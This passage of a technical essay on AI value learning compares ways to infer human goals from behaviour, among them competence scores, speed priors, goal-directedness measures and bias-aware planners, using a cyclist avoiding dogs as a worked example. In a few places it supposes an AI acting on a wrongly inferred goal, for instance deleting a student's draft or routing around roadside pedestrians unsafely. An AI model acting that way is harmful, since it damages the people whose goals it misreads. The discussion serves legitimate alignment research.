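| Nothing (every ride scores the same) | 2 | 0 | −2 |

In the scattered version, "get home" beats the list of branches by about 18 to 1, and the learner concludes that she wants to get home and sometimes errs. In the dog version, "get home without meeting dogs" beats "get home" by about 84 to 1. The rule also rejects the useless explanations from earlier. Staying away from home scores almost nothing because nearly every random ride achieves it at least as well as hers does, and wanting nothing scores nothing because every ride does equally well. The greedy pair's reward function, which is the list of branches in the second row, loses because it is long.

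The 84 to 1 ratio in the dog version would be the same if she had a phobia and hated having it, because her policy would be the same. Either way, an AI using this rule would route her around the dogs for the rest of her life.

### Scattered errors and biases

*Finding Goals in the World Model* claims that, as the AI's model of the world improves, the estimate produced by its rule should get closer and closer to the person's utility function, "even if the operator is in many ways irrational". It argues that low competence will explain irrational behaviour better than odd exceptions in the utility function will.

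The cyclist example shows when this is true. Treating her three exceptions as mistakes lowers g from 20 to 9.6, a loss of 10.4 bits. Treating them as wishes requires extra bits to describe them. The learner calls them mistakes if the description is longer than 10.4 bits and wishes if it is shorter. For scattered exceptions, the description is always longer than the loss in g, on rides of any length, so the claim holds for scattered errors provided that they are in the minority and the learner has to state their number and positions.

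A systematic bias, by contrast, follows a rule, and if the rule is short the learner will add it to the utility function. More evidence makes the learner more confident in that addition. On a ride of 100 forks with 15 exceptions, counting the exceptions as mistakes lowers the competence score by about 58 bits. Listing 15 scattered exceptions would add more than that to the utility function, so "get home" still beats the list by over 80 to 1. The clause about dogs still adds only 4 bits, so the goal with that clause beats "get home" by 54 bits, or about 18 quadrillion to 1, even if the woman has a phobia and the clause is wrong.

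The rule fails in this way because it contains an unstated model of human error. Suppose that an agent picks at random among all the policies that meet some standard for her own goal. If her goal is to get home and her standard is at least 17 homeward branches, her ride has a probability of 1/1,351, because 1,351 rides meet that standard. If her goal is to take exactly the branches she took, the probability is 1. The ratio is 10.4 bits, as before. The competence rule is therefore Bayes' rule with this agent as the planner and with the standard chosen to fit the behaviour best. Such an agent is no more likely to go wrong at the three forks with dogs than at any other three, so the learner mistakes her phobia of dogs for a preference.

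The post considers the possibility that people score badly on the utility functions they would endorse and well on others. In that case, an AI would find a simple utility function whose best outcomes the person would reject. The post treats it as more likely that people are imperfect but fairly good maximisers of something close to what they want, and it says that tests could settle the question. Such a test would need an independent record of what people endorse, which is what the AI was supposed to infer.

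### How much weight competence should get

Nothing in the argument so far fixes the exchange rate of one bit of competence for one bit of description. The post admits that the right rate is probably different and suggests finding it by experiment, using simpler test agents with known goals. With a weight w on competence, the rule becomes

P(U | policy) ∝ 2^(w × g(U) − K(U))

and the cyclist's net scores change as follows.

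| w | Get home | Exactly these branches (scattered) | Home without meeting dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | −1.6 | −12.5 | −2.0 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 21 |

If the weight is above about 1.4, the learner treats even scattered slips as preferences. Below about 0.38, it treats the detours around dogs as mistakes, which would be right for the phobic rider but wrong for the one who dislikes dogs. No weight therefore gives the right answer for both riders.

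Low weights can also stop the AI from learning any aim. Below 0.31, the goal of nothing at all, which takes 2 bits, beats "get home". If that goal took only 1 bit, no weight would make "get home" the winner in the dog version.

Test agents would help only if their errors resembled human ones. Agents that make random errors would support any weight low enough to count those errors as errors rather than as part of the goal, and they wouldn't help the programmers decide how to treat phobias. The programmers could include agents with built-in phobias, but they would have to decide which part of each agent's program was the goal and which part was the phobia. Using the resulting weight on people would then apply those same decisions to them.

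The constant β in the evolutionary prior raises a similar difficulty. A planner that slips at 15% of forks averages 14 on random goals, so at β = 1 it has about 1/400 of the perfect planner's weight. It also gives the cyclist's exact ride a probability of only about 1 in 4,700. These two penalties together outweigh the 14.5 bits it takes to list her scattered exceptions. If the two planners are equally long, the learner's posterior odds are about 79 to 1 that she wanted every turn she took.

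A footnote to the post suggests that the weight should rise quickly with competence and fall again past some point, because people are intelligent but not perfect. Suppose it rises up to g = 12 and then falls at the same rate. The two goals with g = 20 then get credit for only 4 bits, and "get home" wins the dog version by more than 700 to 1. This shape lets the learner expect mistakes, but it also lowers the weight of every goal that a person pursues perfectly. The rider who dislikes dogs pursues her aim without error on this ride, yet the learner would infer that she was trying to get home and making mistakes.

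### Which worlds to test in

The competence score also depends on where the policies run. Suppose the cyclist follows the same policy in three towns with 20 forks each, always turning away from dogs and otherwise riding home. In a town without dogs, "get home" and "get home without meeting dogs" both have g = 20, and the shorter goal wins by 16 to 1. With dogs on three of the homeward branches, the longer goal wins by 84 to 1. With dogs on ten of them, she heads for home at only half the forks. More than half of all random rides do at least as well, so g for "get home" falls to 0.8 and the longer goal wins by about 39,000 to 1.

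Someone therefore has to choose the distribution of worlds, and *Finding Goals in the World Model* leaves that choice open. One option is to use the AI's current beliefs. An agent who is about to die would then be about to die in every test, which makes it hard to evaluate. Starting each test from the beginning of the agent's life would avoid this, but the authors thought it odd and difficult. Kosoy suggests the other option, a simplicity prior over worlds. The authors found this even stranger, because extremely simple and unrealistic worlds would dominate the score. A very simple town probably has no dogs, so tests there would favour "get home" whatever the cyclist thinks about dogs.

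Goals that are easy to satisfy get little credit. A woman who cares about having air to breathe earns no competence score for breathing on an ordinary day, since a rider acting at random would breathe just as well. If all the test worlds have plenty of air, the learner has no reason to include air in her utility function, and an AI that maximised the learned function would have no reason to protect the air. Test worlds in which air runs out would reveal that she wants it, but only if the programmers gave those worlds enough weight.

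The choice of random policies matters too. If they are drawn by coin toss, a goal that she satisfies perfectly gains one bit of g at every two-way choice, while a goal that she satisfies 85% of the time gains only about 0.4. A person's brain is finite, so the goal "do what this brain would do" has a long but fixed description, and she satisfies it perfectly because the brain's workings also determine her errors. If that description took a billion bits, the goal would overtake "get home" after about 1.6 billion two-way choices, and the learner would return to R_π. Kosoy proposed drawing the random policies from a simplicity prior instead, which changes this result.

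### Agents and devices

So far the learner has assumed that there is a goal to find. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) calculate the probability that a system has one. They call a system a device if it is best described by how it reacts to its inputs, and an agent if it is best described by what it optimises. A falling stone is easier to predict with Newton's laws than by assuming that it wants to reach the ground, because that assumption does not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are about equally simple.

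They give agents and devices equal prior probability, which leads to

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the average probability of the behaviour over all the agents considered, and M_d is the same for devices. Each agent has a goal and an "ε-greedy" planner, which takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise. If every value of ε is equally likely beforehand, and each choice has two options of which one is best, the probability of the behaviour under a goal is

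P(behaviour | goal) = 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, T⁺)]

T is the number of choices, T⁺ is the number of times the agent took the best option, and C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ items from T. For the cyclist and "get home", this is 1/(21 × 1,140), or 1/23,940. For a goal that her ride satisfies perfectly, it is 1/21.

Adding the same simplicity weights as before gives almost the same results as the competence score. "Get home" beats the list of scattered branches by 21 to 1 instead of 18 to 1, and "get home without meeting dogs" beats "get home" by 71 to 1 instead of 84 to 1. The ε-greedy planner is also equally likely to err at every fork, so it cannot represent a phobia either.

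The device model is a table that gives the probability of each action in each context. If the contexts are "dog on the homeward branch" and "no dog", the model gives the cyclist's ride a probability of 1/18 × 1/4, or 1/72. If "get home" is the only goal on the list, the odds that she is a device are more than 300 to 1. If "get home without meeting dogs" is also on the list and equally likely, the probability that she is an agent rises to 63%. But the comparison treats the whole rider as either an agent or a device, so it has no category for a phobic person, who is an agent with one device-like habit.

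Orseau and colleagues tested their method in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device's next move depended on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability, so a lower number means a better explanation, and a difference of 2.3 is a factor of ten in probability.

| Path | Device | Agent |
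|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The 66-step path supports the idea that errors can show up as lower competence. The system wasted 30 steps, but the learner still recognised it as an agent because it was unlikely to have reached the balloon by accident.

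Two of the other results depended on what the experimenters had included in the model. The learner classified the path that changed direction as an agent's only because the model included agents that switch goals. Without those, the agent score was 92.1, and the learner would have classified the system as a device. A reactive description fit the wall-follower better than an agent description did, but the model didn't include avoiding walls as a goal, so the experiment doesn't show how that goal would have scored.

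The method is subject to a version of Armstrong and Mindermann's bound when the devices include every program. One of those programs is an interpreter that can run any agent. The best device explanation is therefore longer than the best agent explanation by at most the length of that interpreter, so a simplicity prior can favour the agent only by that much.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also take prediction as the test, but they measure the degree to which a system pursues a goal. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For each level of success by a utility function U, one finds the most random policy that reaches it. Among these policies, one picks the one that best predicts the agent's actions, and MEG is its advantage in prediction over pure chance:

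MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ (log π_β(action) − log 1/n) ]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, n is the number of actions available at each, and E_π is the average over what the agent actually does. In the standard setting, where the next state depends only on the current state and action, π_β chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(β × value). The value includes what can follow from the action. When β is high, the policy rarely chooses worse actions.

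Their example is a mouse that moves left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting policy predicts its moves with an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so its MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69. The cyclist would score 7.8 bits for "get home", compared with her competence score of 9.6. She would score 20 bits for a goal that only her ride satisfies.

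Unlike Kosoy's score, MEG allows β to be negative, so an agent that does as badly as possible by a utility function scores as high as one that does as well as possible. "Get home" and "stay away from home" both get 7.8 bits. This makes sense if the measure shows how unlikely it is that an agent's performance was an accident, which is how MacDermott and colleagues describe it. They note that giving the score a minus sign when the agent does worse than chance would separate the two. A value learner would need that change to exclude the negated pair.

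MEG also does not penalise complicated goals. If the class of utility functions is flexible enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting utility depend only on chosen variables, such as the states of the world. This again restricts goals to outcomes, and still allows "get home without meeting dogs". They add that a strongly goal-directed system can look aimless if we measure the wrong variables.

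They ran two experiments in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which the agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. In the first, they replaced more and more of an optimal agent's moves with random ones, which are the scattered kind of error. The agent's MEG fell towards zero, as it should, both for the reward function they had used and for the best-fitting one that a small neural network could find.

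In the second experiment, the agents were optimal but the goal got easier, growing from one square to a strip of two, three or four squares along each of two edges. MEG for the true reward function fell, because success was now weaker evidence of the agent's intentions. MEG for the best-fitting reward function stayed high, because the agents went to the nearest goal squares and a reward for only those squares explained their behaviour better than the true reward did.

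This is a problem for using such a score to learn what people want. Any square in the strip would have satisfied the agents equally, but a learner that picks the highest-scoring goal would attribute to them a narrower goal than they had. An AI that acted on it might pass up an equally good square to reach the nearest one. Similarly, a person who always buys bread at the closest shop would seem to want that shop's bread in particular. Kosoy's g also tends to favour narrower goals, because they are harder to achieve by luck, and K(U) counteracts this only when the narrower goal takes enough extra bits to describe.

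*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such score can be objective, and that it only shows how well a formal model fits a system. In one example, a mouse in a grid ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse is pursuing the black hole depends on how the modeller describes its choices and their effects. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that MEG treats the rest of the world as random, whereas two mice competing for the same cheese each have to reason about the other, which makes the calculation grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

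Rajcic and Søgaard's most relevant objection for value learning is about granularity. If a goal is a list of conditions, it is unclear how to tell whether an agent is pursuing that list or the same list with one more condition. For example, a tennis player may want to win a match, or to win it within a certain time. The cyclist's 4-bit clause about dogs is another such condition. A complexity penalty does give an answer, so the objection is less damaging to Kosoy's rule than to MEG. But the answer depends on the clause's length in some programming language, and that length has no obvious connection to whether the cyclist is glad of her detours.

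They also discuss a method by Everitt and colleagues that tries to keep a learner from mistaking a weak agent for an unwilling one. The experimenters first measure what a system can do in controlled tasks, then work out the best it could do on a new task with those abilities and compare that with what it actually does. For the cyclist, this would establish how often her attention wanders when there are no dogs around, but not how to classify her fear of them. If she rides past a dog when someone pays her £100, the experimenters could conclude that she is able to but usually doesn't want to, or that the money briefly overcame an inability she would like to lose.

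## What limits on computing time add

Description length doesn't measure how long a program takes to run, so a simplicity prior can favour a planner that no cyclist could carry out in the second or two before a turn. A penalty on running time is meant to correct this, but it changes almost nothing when applied to the whole explanation of a person's behaviour. It does remove a serious defect when applied to the random policies in the competence score, though someone then has to choose the size of the penalty.

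### Levin complexity and the speed prior

Suppose the cyclist becomes a courier with 15 parcels to deliver each day, and we want a program that prints the shortest route. A short program can try every order of the 15 addresses, but it has about 1.3 trillion orders to try. A program that prints a stored answer finishes almost at once, but it needs 4 bits for every address, so it gets longer with each day it covers.

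*Levin complexity*, or Kt, counts both costs:

Kt(x) = min over programs p that produce x of [ length(p) + log₂ time(p) ]

Each doubling of the running time carries the same penalty as one more bit of program. A search through all strings of n bits therefore carries about the same penalty as writing n bits into the program.

In 2002, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published a prior based on this idea, called the speed prior. He had started from the principle, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, that the total probability of everything that takes longer than t to compute should be inversely proportional to t. His construction runs all programs in phases. In phase i, each program of up to i bits gets 2^(i − length) steps, so shorter programs get more time. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before and gets half the probability. In *The New AI*, he described the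 speed prior as a measure based on the fastest way of describing an object instead of the shortest.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that Schmidhuber's prior is equal, up to a constant factor, to

S(x) = Σ 2^(−2 × length(p)) / time(p)

where the sum runs over the programs that produce x. They also proposed a variant that follows Levin's measure directly:

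S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)) / time(p)

S_Kt and Schmidhuber's prior both satisfy Schmidhuber's principle, but they trade program length against running time at different rates. Adding one bit to a program lowers its weight as much as doubling its running time under S_Kt, and as much as quadrupling it under Schmidhuber's prior. The table scores the courier's programs under both priors, assuming that the search program takes 50 bits, the instruction to print a stored answer takes 20 bits, and trying one order counts as one step. A lower score means a higher weight.

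| Program | Length | Steps | Cost under S_Kt | Cost under Schmidhuber's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, one day | 50 | 1.3 trillion | 90.3 | 140.3 |
| Stored answer, one day | 80 | 15 | 83.9 | 163.9 |
| Search, ten days | 50 | 13 trillion | 93.6 | 143.6 |
| Stored answers, ten days | 620 | 150 | 627.2 | 1,247.2 |

For a single day, S_Kt favours the stored answer by about 80 to 1, while Schmidhuber's prior favours the search by about 13 million to 1. For ten days, both favour the search.

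Filan and colleagues proved that both priors predict well. On a sequence that a deterministic program can generate in polynomial time, the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. But compatible pairs of planner and goal all lead to the same predictions, so a value learner needs the prior to do more than predict well.

### Penalising the whole explanation

A natural proposal is to replace K with Kt in the prior over pairs. Kt(p, R) is the combined length of a planner p and a reward function R, plus the logarithm of the time it takes to compute the person's behaviour from them. A degenerate pair that contains the whole policy looks clumsy, so one might hope it is also slow to compute with.

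It isn't. The proof that the degenerate pairs are short still works with Kt in place of K. Any compatible pair is still a program for the policy π, and the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself because its planner never evaluates the reward. So, for two small constants a and b,

Kt(indifferent pair) ≤ Kt(π) + b ≤ Kt(p, R) + a + b

The indifferent pair is therefore never worse than the intended one by more than a constant. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof of a version of this result in an appendix.

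The greedy pair's reward function has to run the policy once for every action the planner considers. With two branches at each fork, this doubles the running time and adds one bit to Kt. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a harsher measure that adds the number of steps instead of its logarithm, so doubling a million steps would add a million to the complexity. They avoid this by letting the planner read the reward function's program. If the program only checks actions against a stored policy, the planner runs the policy once and returns the result.

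The negated pair survives too, since reversing a reward function twice takes hardly any time.

A time penalty can even count against the intended pair. An explanation in which the courier wants short rounds must include a way of finding them, which takes time that a stored policy doesn't need. The penalty also matters for Kokotajlo's hypothesis that the shortest program for a person's behaviour runs the intended planner on the intended goal. The program with the best combined score for length and time will probably replace some of that planning with ready-made responses, which makes it less likely to divide cleanly into planner and goal.

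### Limiting the random policies

*Finding Goals in the World Model* does not specify how to draw the random policies in the competence score g. If coin tosses determine the policies, the goal "do what this brain would do" eventually scores higher than every sensible goal. Drawing each policy with weight 2^(−length), where length is the size of its program in bits, prevents this. If a program for the brain takes a billion bits, the chance of drawing it is at least one in 2^(1 billion). The score for copying the brain then stays at or below a billion, however many choices the person makes, and the description of that goal is also about a billion bits long.

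Unfortunately, the same thing happens to every other goal. Consider the program "find the policy that does best by U, by exhaustive search". It contains a description of U, and s further bits for the search and the test worlds. Nobody does better by U than this program does, so

Pr(a random policy does at least as well as the person) ≥ 2^(−(K(U) + s))

and therefore

g(U) ≤ K(U) + s

The net score g − K cannot exceed s for any goal or person. No published theorem appears to give this bound in this form, but these two lines are enough to derive it.

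Suppose s is 3 bits for the cyclist at the 20 forks. "Get home without meeting dogs" had a net score of 11 when the random policies were coin tosses, but now neither it nor any other goal can score above 3. A random policy may reach a net score of 3 on some goal as often as one time in eight, so the learner has little evidence that the cyclist has any goal.

The derivation assumes that some program can find the best policy. In Kosoy's own version, no program can find the exact optimum, because the test worlds include everything a program could generate. The bound would therefore not apply to a perfect agent, but it would still apply to a person, because a search that runs for an absurdly long time can get very close to the optimum, and that running time takes few bits to specify. A reader of Kosoy's research agenda made a closely related point, that explicit optimisers may get low scores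 because they are such short programs. Kosoy agreed that this was important and said it was why she expected the version without time limits to be only a toy model.

Excluding slow policies removes the bound. Suppose the courier's goal of short rounds takes 40 bits to describe and the search instruction takes 10. Without a time limit, her net score is at most 10. Now suppose a limit excludes the exhaustive search, and the shortest remaining program that matches her rounds takes 300 bits because it consists of many rules of thumb about hills and one-way streets. Kosoy's later version of the score uses the length of this program in place of the probability, so g is 300 and the net score is 300 − 40 = 260.

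Limits on computing time mainly add a way to distinguish her real aim from the goal of doing exactly what she does. Her real aim is easy to describe but hard to pursue, whereas copying her is no harder to do than to describe. If the limit allows a program for her own policy, that program still matches her perfectly and is about as long as the description of the copying goal, so that goal gains nothing from the limit.

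Limiting computing time doesn't help in the example with the dogs. The search compares only two branches at each fork, so it is already fast, and no reasonable limit would exclude it. The bound on her net score stays at 3 for both "get home" and "get home without meeting dogs".

### Where to set the limit

The limit has to allow the person's own policy and exclude exhaustive search. If it is too strict, it will exclude any program that runs for as long as she thinks. The remaining policies will mostly be lookup tables, which behave much like coin tosses. A table that matches her exactly must grow with every new situation, while the description of the goal "do what this brain would do" stays the same length, so that goal will again be the most probable. Applying the same limit to goals would prevent this, but it would also exclude any real aim that takes a long time to evaluate. If the limit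 is too generous, it will allow exhaustive search, and no goal will be clearly more probable than the others.

Some goals may have no suitable time limit. A brain has tens of billions of neurons, so a program that simulates one for a minute could easily take more than the 1.3 trillion steps that the courier's search needs, and a limit that allowed such a program would also allow the search. With 25 parcels there are about 10^25 orders, too many to check. But a textbook method that builds long routes out of the best short ones needs only about 20 billion steps. If that method takes 60 bits more to write than the goal does, the courier's net score cannot exceed 60. How much credit a person gets for pursuing a goal therefore depends partly on whether anyone could write a short, fast program for it.

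A short program can also get around a limit on the time per decision by doing the whole search before the first decision, storing the results in an enormous table and looking up each answer quickly afterwards. Kosoy's proposed measure of complexity closes this loophole by counting preparation too. It adds five quantities, weighted by what she calls prices: the length of the program, the memory it uses in preparation and in operation, and the logarithms of the time it takes in each.

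Nothing in the theory fixes these prices. The best argument for Levin's rate of one bit per doubling comes from the cost of searching for programs. A universal solver that tries all programs, giving each a share of time according to its length, finds a solution within

2^(length of the best program) × (running time of the best program)

as *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) explains. The logarithm of this is length plus log time, which is Levin's cost. So his rate is the right one for a solver that starts from nothing. The same paper points out that experience lets a solver encode useful programs more briefly, by reusing parts of earlier solutions. A person's habits of thought come from evolution and a lifetime of practice, and there is no particular reason why they should obey the exchange rate for a search from scratch.

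Counting the logic gates in a circuit would avoid the need for an explicit rate of exchange between description length and computation, because each gate adds to both. But the choice of measure still sets a rate implicitly, and it is still unclear why that rate should suit people.

Kosoy hopes to avoid limits imposed from outside by finding what she calls a frugal prior, based on a language for describing worlds in which planning is feasible from the start. In one candidate, descriptions combine separate parts of the world and processes on different timescales, and a program can find the best policy in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the description. This would greatly help an AI that has to plan, but it may be less helpful for recognising goals, because where the best policy is quick to find, a short planner can again match a person. The logarithm of the planner's running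 time would then be most of what is left to distinguish the person's goal.

### Habits that look like aims

Many mistakes are also fast and simple. Suppose the cyclist rides home along Mill Road every day out of habit, although a new bridge has made another route shorter. One explanation is that she wants to ride along Mill Road, and pursuing that aim takes 20 steps, one at each fork. Another is that she wants a quick ride, worked out a route years ago in 1,000 steps, and has repeated it ever since, for a total of 1,020 steps. S_Kt therefore gives the first explanation 51 times as much weight for its speed alone, and an AI that accepts that explanation will have no reason to tell her about the bridge.

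In the dog example, the effect is tiny and runs in the opposite direction. A planner that shies away from dogs can skip its planning at three forks out of 20, which saves at most 15% of the time. That saving multiplies the weight of the phobia explanation by at most 1.18, so a ten-bit difference in how two programming languages describe fear and dislike would overwhelm it.

A speed penalty also favours goals that leave out considerations that haven't yet affected the observed behaviour. Suppose an AI watches a cyclist who wants to avoid hitting anyone, and so has to consider everyone near the road. If only people directly ahead of her affected how she rode while the AI watched, a goal that mentions only those people predicts her riding just as well and takes less time to evaluate. A simplicity prior might still favour the general goal, because it needs no clause about where people are. A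 strong speed penalty would favour the narrower goal, and the AI might then plan routes that endanger people at the side of the road.

### Resource rationality

A value learner can base its limits on computing time on measured human limits instead of an abstract penalty. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths are among the researchers who developed *resource rationality*, the idea that people make the best use they can of limited time, memory and attention. On this view, people often make mistakes because further thought would have taken more time and effort than it was worth. Psychologists can measure how much a person can hold in memory or how far ahead she plans, and some have estimated planning depth from choices in simple economic games. These measurements offer a reply to the objection that the learner's time limits are arbitrary. The learner can also use the limits to predict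 which mistakes a person will make. If it knows that a chess player can look only three moves ahead, it need not conclude that she wanted to lose her queen on the sixth move.

The idea makes a definite prediction about the scattered version of the ride. Suppose checking a signpost takes the cyclist five seconds, and she takes the wrong branch 15% of the time when she doesn't check. Checking is worth the time only where a wrong turn would delay her by more than about 33 seconds. If her three exceptions delayed her by 20 seconds each, they are the sort of mistake a sensible rider with limited attention would make. If they delayed her by four minutes each, skipping a check would have saved five seconds but lost her 36 on average, and inattention becomes a poor explanation. The random-slip models couldn't be tested this way, because they treated every fork alike.

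Suppose each detour around the dogs adds four minutes. The learner can then rule out inattention, but it still has to decide whether the person prefers to avoid dogs or is acting on a fear. A phobia is not a shortage of time to think, but a resource-rational account could treat the avoidance as a rule that takes little computation, "avoid dogs without stopping to look for a chain", which works well where most dogs run loose. The detours would then be mistakes on this road. But this account has to assume which surroundings shaped the rule and what the rule was for.

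Armstrong and Mindermann raise this problem when they briefly discuss the idea. They accept that it could, in theory, recast many biases as the best use of limited computation in an "ancestral" range of environments, and so provide a prior over human planning algorithms. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it wrongly assumes people's goals are roughly evolution's goals. The cyclist may have learned the rule herself, as a child among loose dogs, but the learner would then face the same problem of needing to know what she was trying to achieve as a child.

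The effort of thinking raises a similar difficulty. Resource rationality has to put effort and outcomes on one scale, and if the learner can give effort any weight, it can explain almost any mistake as a rational way to save effort. An experimenter can estimate the weight by offering someone a reward and seeing how hard she works for it, but only by assuming how much she wants the reward. That assumption may be safe for money in a laboratory. Applying the estimate to a ride past dogs also requires assuming that she minds the effort of thinking no more when she is frightened.

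## Building in or learning a model of human error

Programmers can write down a model of how people err and test it, instead of deriving the prior over planners from description length or computing time. Most algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning model people as one of three planners, which *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists as perfect optimisation, *Boltzmann rationality* (or noisy rationality) and the related maximal causal entropy. Choosing one amounts to a prior that gives all its weight to a single kind of planner.

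### Noisy rationality

For a noisily rational person, the chance of an action grows exponentially with its value, much as in the policies that MEG uses to measure goal-directedness:

P(action | situation) ∝ e^(β × Q(action))

Q is the total reward she can expect if she takes the action now and chooses perfectly afterwards, and β again sets how reliably she picks the better actions.

Suppose the cyclist takes the correct branch 85% of the time at forks where a wrong turn delays her by one minute. The formula then predicts that she chooses correctly 64% of the time where the delay is 20 seconds, and 99.9% of the time where it is four minutes. A learner can use the formula in reverse to estimate how much she cares about each fork from how often she goes wrong there.

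β and the rewards appear in the formula only as a product. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a learner that assumes the wrong β therefore recovers the same reward function on a different scale, which is harmless.

The formula also leaves out things that do matter, such as the difficulty of finding the best action. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one in a maze. The agent walks to the orange star when the path is easy to find, but settles for the blue star when the path is equally long but harder to find. Noisy rationality predicts the same behaviour in both mazes, because the values of the actions are the same.

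The formula also treats each choice as independent of earlier ones. Suppose the cyclist has met two dogs and taken a detour both times. If the learner's model is that she only wants to get home and errs at 15% of forks, the probability of a detour at the third dog is still 15%. If the model allowed for an unknown habit around dogs, with every detour rate equally likely beforehand, the probability would be 75%. For this reason, Laidlaw and Dragan's *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) proposes a prior over whole policies, so that one observed deviation changes later predictions. This prior predicted people's behaviour as well as models trained by imitation, with far less data. However, predicting the cyclist's detours more accurately does not establish whether she wants to make them.

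Finally, noisy rationality assumes that people's errors have no consistent direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. A learner that assumes noisy rationality cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

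### Planners with named biases

An obvious remedy is to add known biases to the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models agents that can have false beliefs and can discount the future *hyperbolically*, so that a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1 and steps of one day, such an agent prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 when the 30th day comes. A *naive* agent doesn't foresee this change of mind, while a *sophisticated* agent does and plans around it.

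The test world is a small grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two doughnut shops. Alice takes the shortest route towards the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to the other doughnut shop, which was closer, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. Her behaviour makes sense for a naive agent. Suppose she starts six steps from the doughnut shop on her route and eight from the café. With k = 1, she sets out for the café if she values it more than 9/7 times as much as the doughnuts. Once she is one step from the doughnuts and three from the café, she gives in if she values the café less than twice as much as the doughnuts. The learner can conclude that she prefers the café and values it between about 1.3 and 2 times as much as the doughnuts. A learner that didn't model the bias could only explain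 her walk as a large amount of random error.

Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, as a sophisticated agent would. If the noodle shop is closed, another explanation is that she was heading there and didn't know it was closed. Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain Alice's walk and 40 to explain Beth's. For each walk, the model and the people agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation, and both rated false beliefs and ordinary preferences above time inconsistency.

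The most demanding test used three episodes in which an agent chose the doughnuts twice and the café once, by Beth's longer route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% said the café, which is hard to distinguish from an even split in a group of that size. The model's answer also depended on its prior over planners, and the probability of a preference for the café rose when Evans and colleagues made very noisy agents less probable in that prior.

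If a bias is missing from the list, the learner attributes the behaviour it causes to the reward function, as with the handicapped optimiser described earlier. Shah and colleagues imagine a learner that knows about hyperbolic discounting but not about the planning fallacy. It might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an AI that accepted this inference might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

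### Planners with limited search

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modelled errors as arising during planning. Their agent searches ahead until its budget runs out, moves to a promising place it found, and searches again from there. Each search gets a random budget, and moderate budgets are the most likely. The learner has a list of possible goals and calculates how likely an agent with each goal would be to make the observed moves.

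In one of their worlds, an agent moves through a maze to collect one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. The agent uses its first key to get closer to the blue gem, without noticing that it needs two other keys, and can then never reach it. The learner still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because an agent with that goal and a small planning budget would have made the same mistake.

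The table shows how often the learner ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of an agent's moves. Both rival methods assume noisy rationality, but the second had access to the observed paths in advance, so it could focus its calculations on the places the agents would visit.

| World | Possible goals | Limited search | Noisy rationality | Noisy rationality with advance access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
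| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The scores of 33% and 5% are no better than guessing. The first rival assumes a perfect planner, which the learner then has to imitate, and in those large worlds it could not finish calculating the values of the actions. Its failure there is therefore not evidence that noisy rationality is a worse account of error. With advance access, noisy rationality did better than limited search in all four worlds at this stage, though limited search had been ahead in three of them after the first quarter of the moves.

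The conditions also favoured the learner. The true goal was always on the list, and the imperfect agents in these tests ran the planning program that the learner assumed, with the same settings. In a separate test with five people, each supplying 30 paths, the learner identified the right goal 79% of the time for gems and 73% for words.

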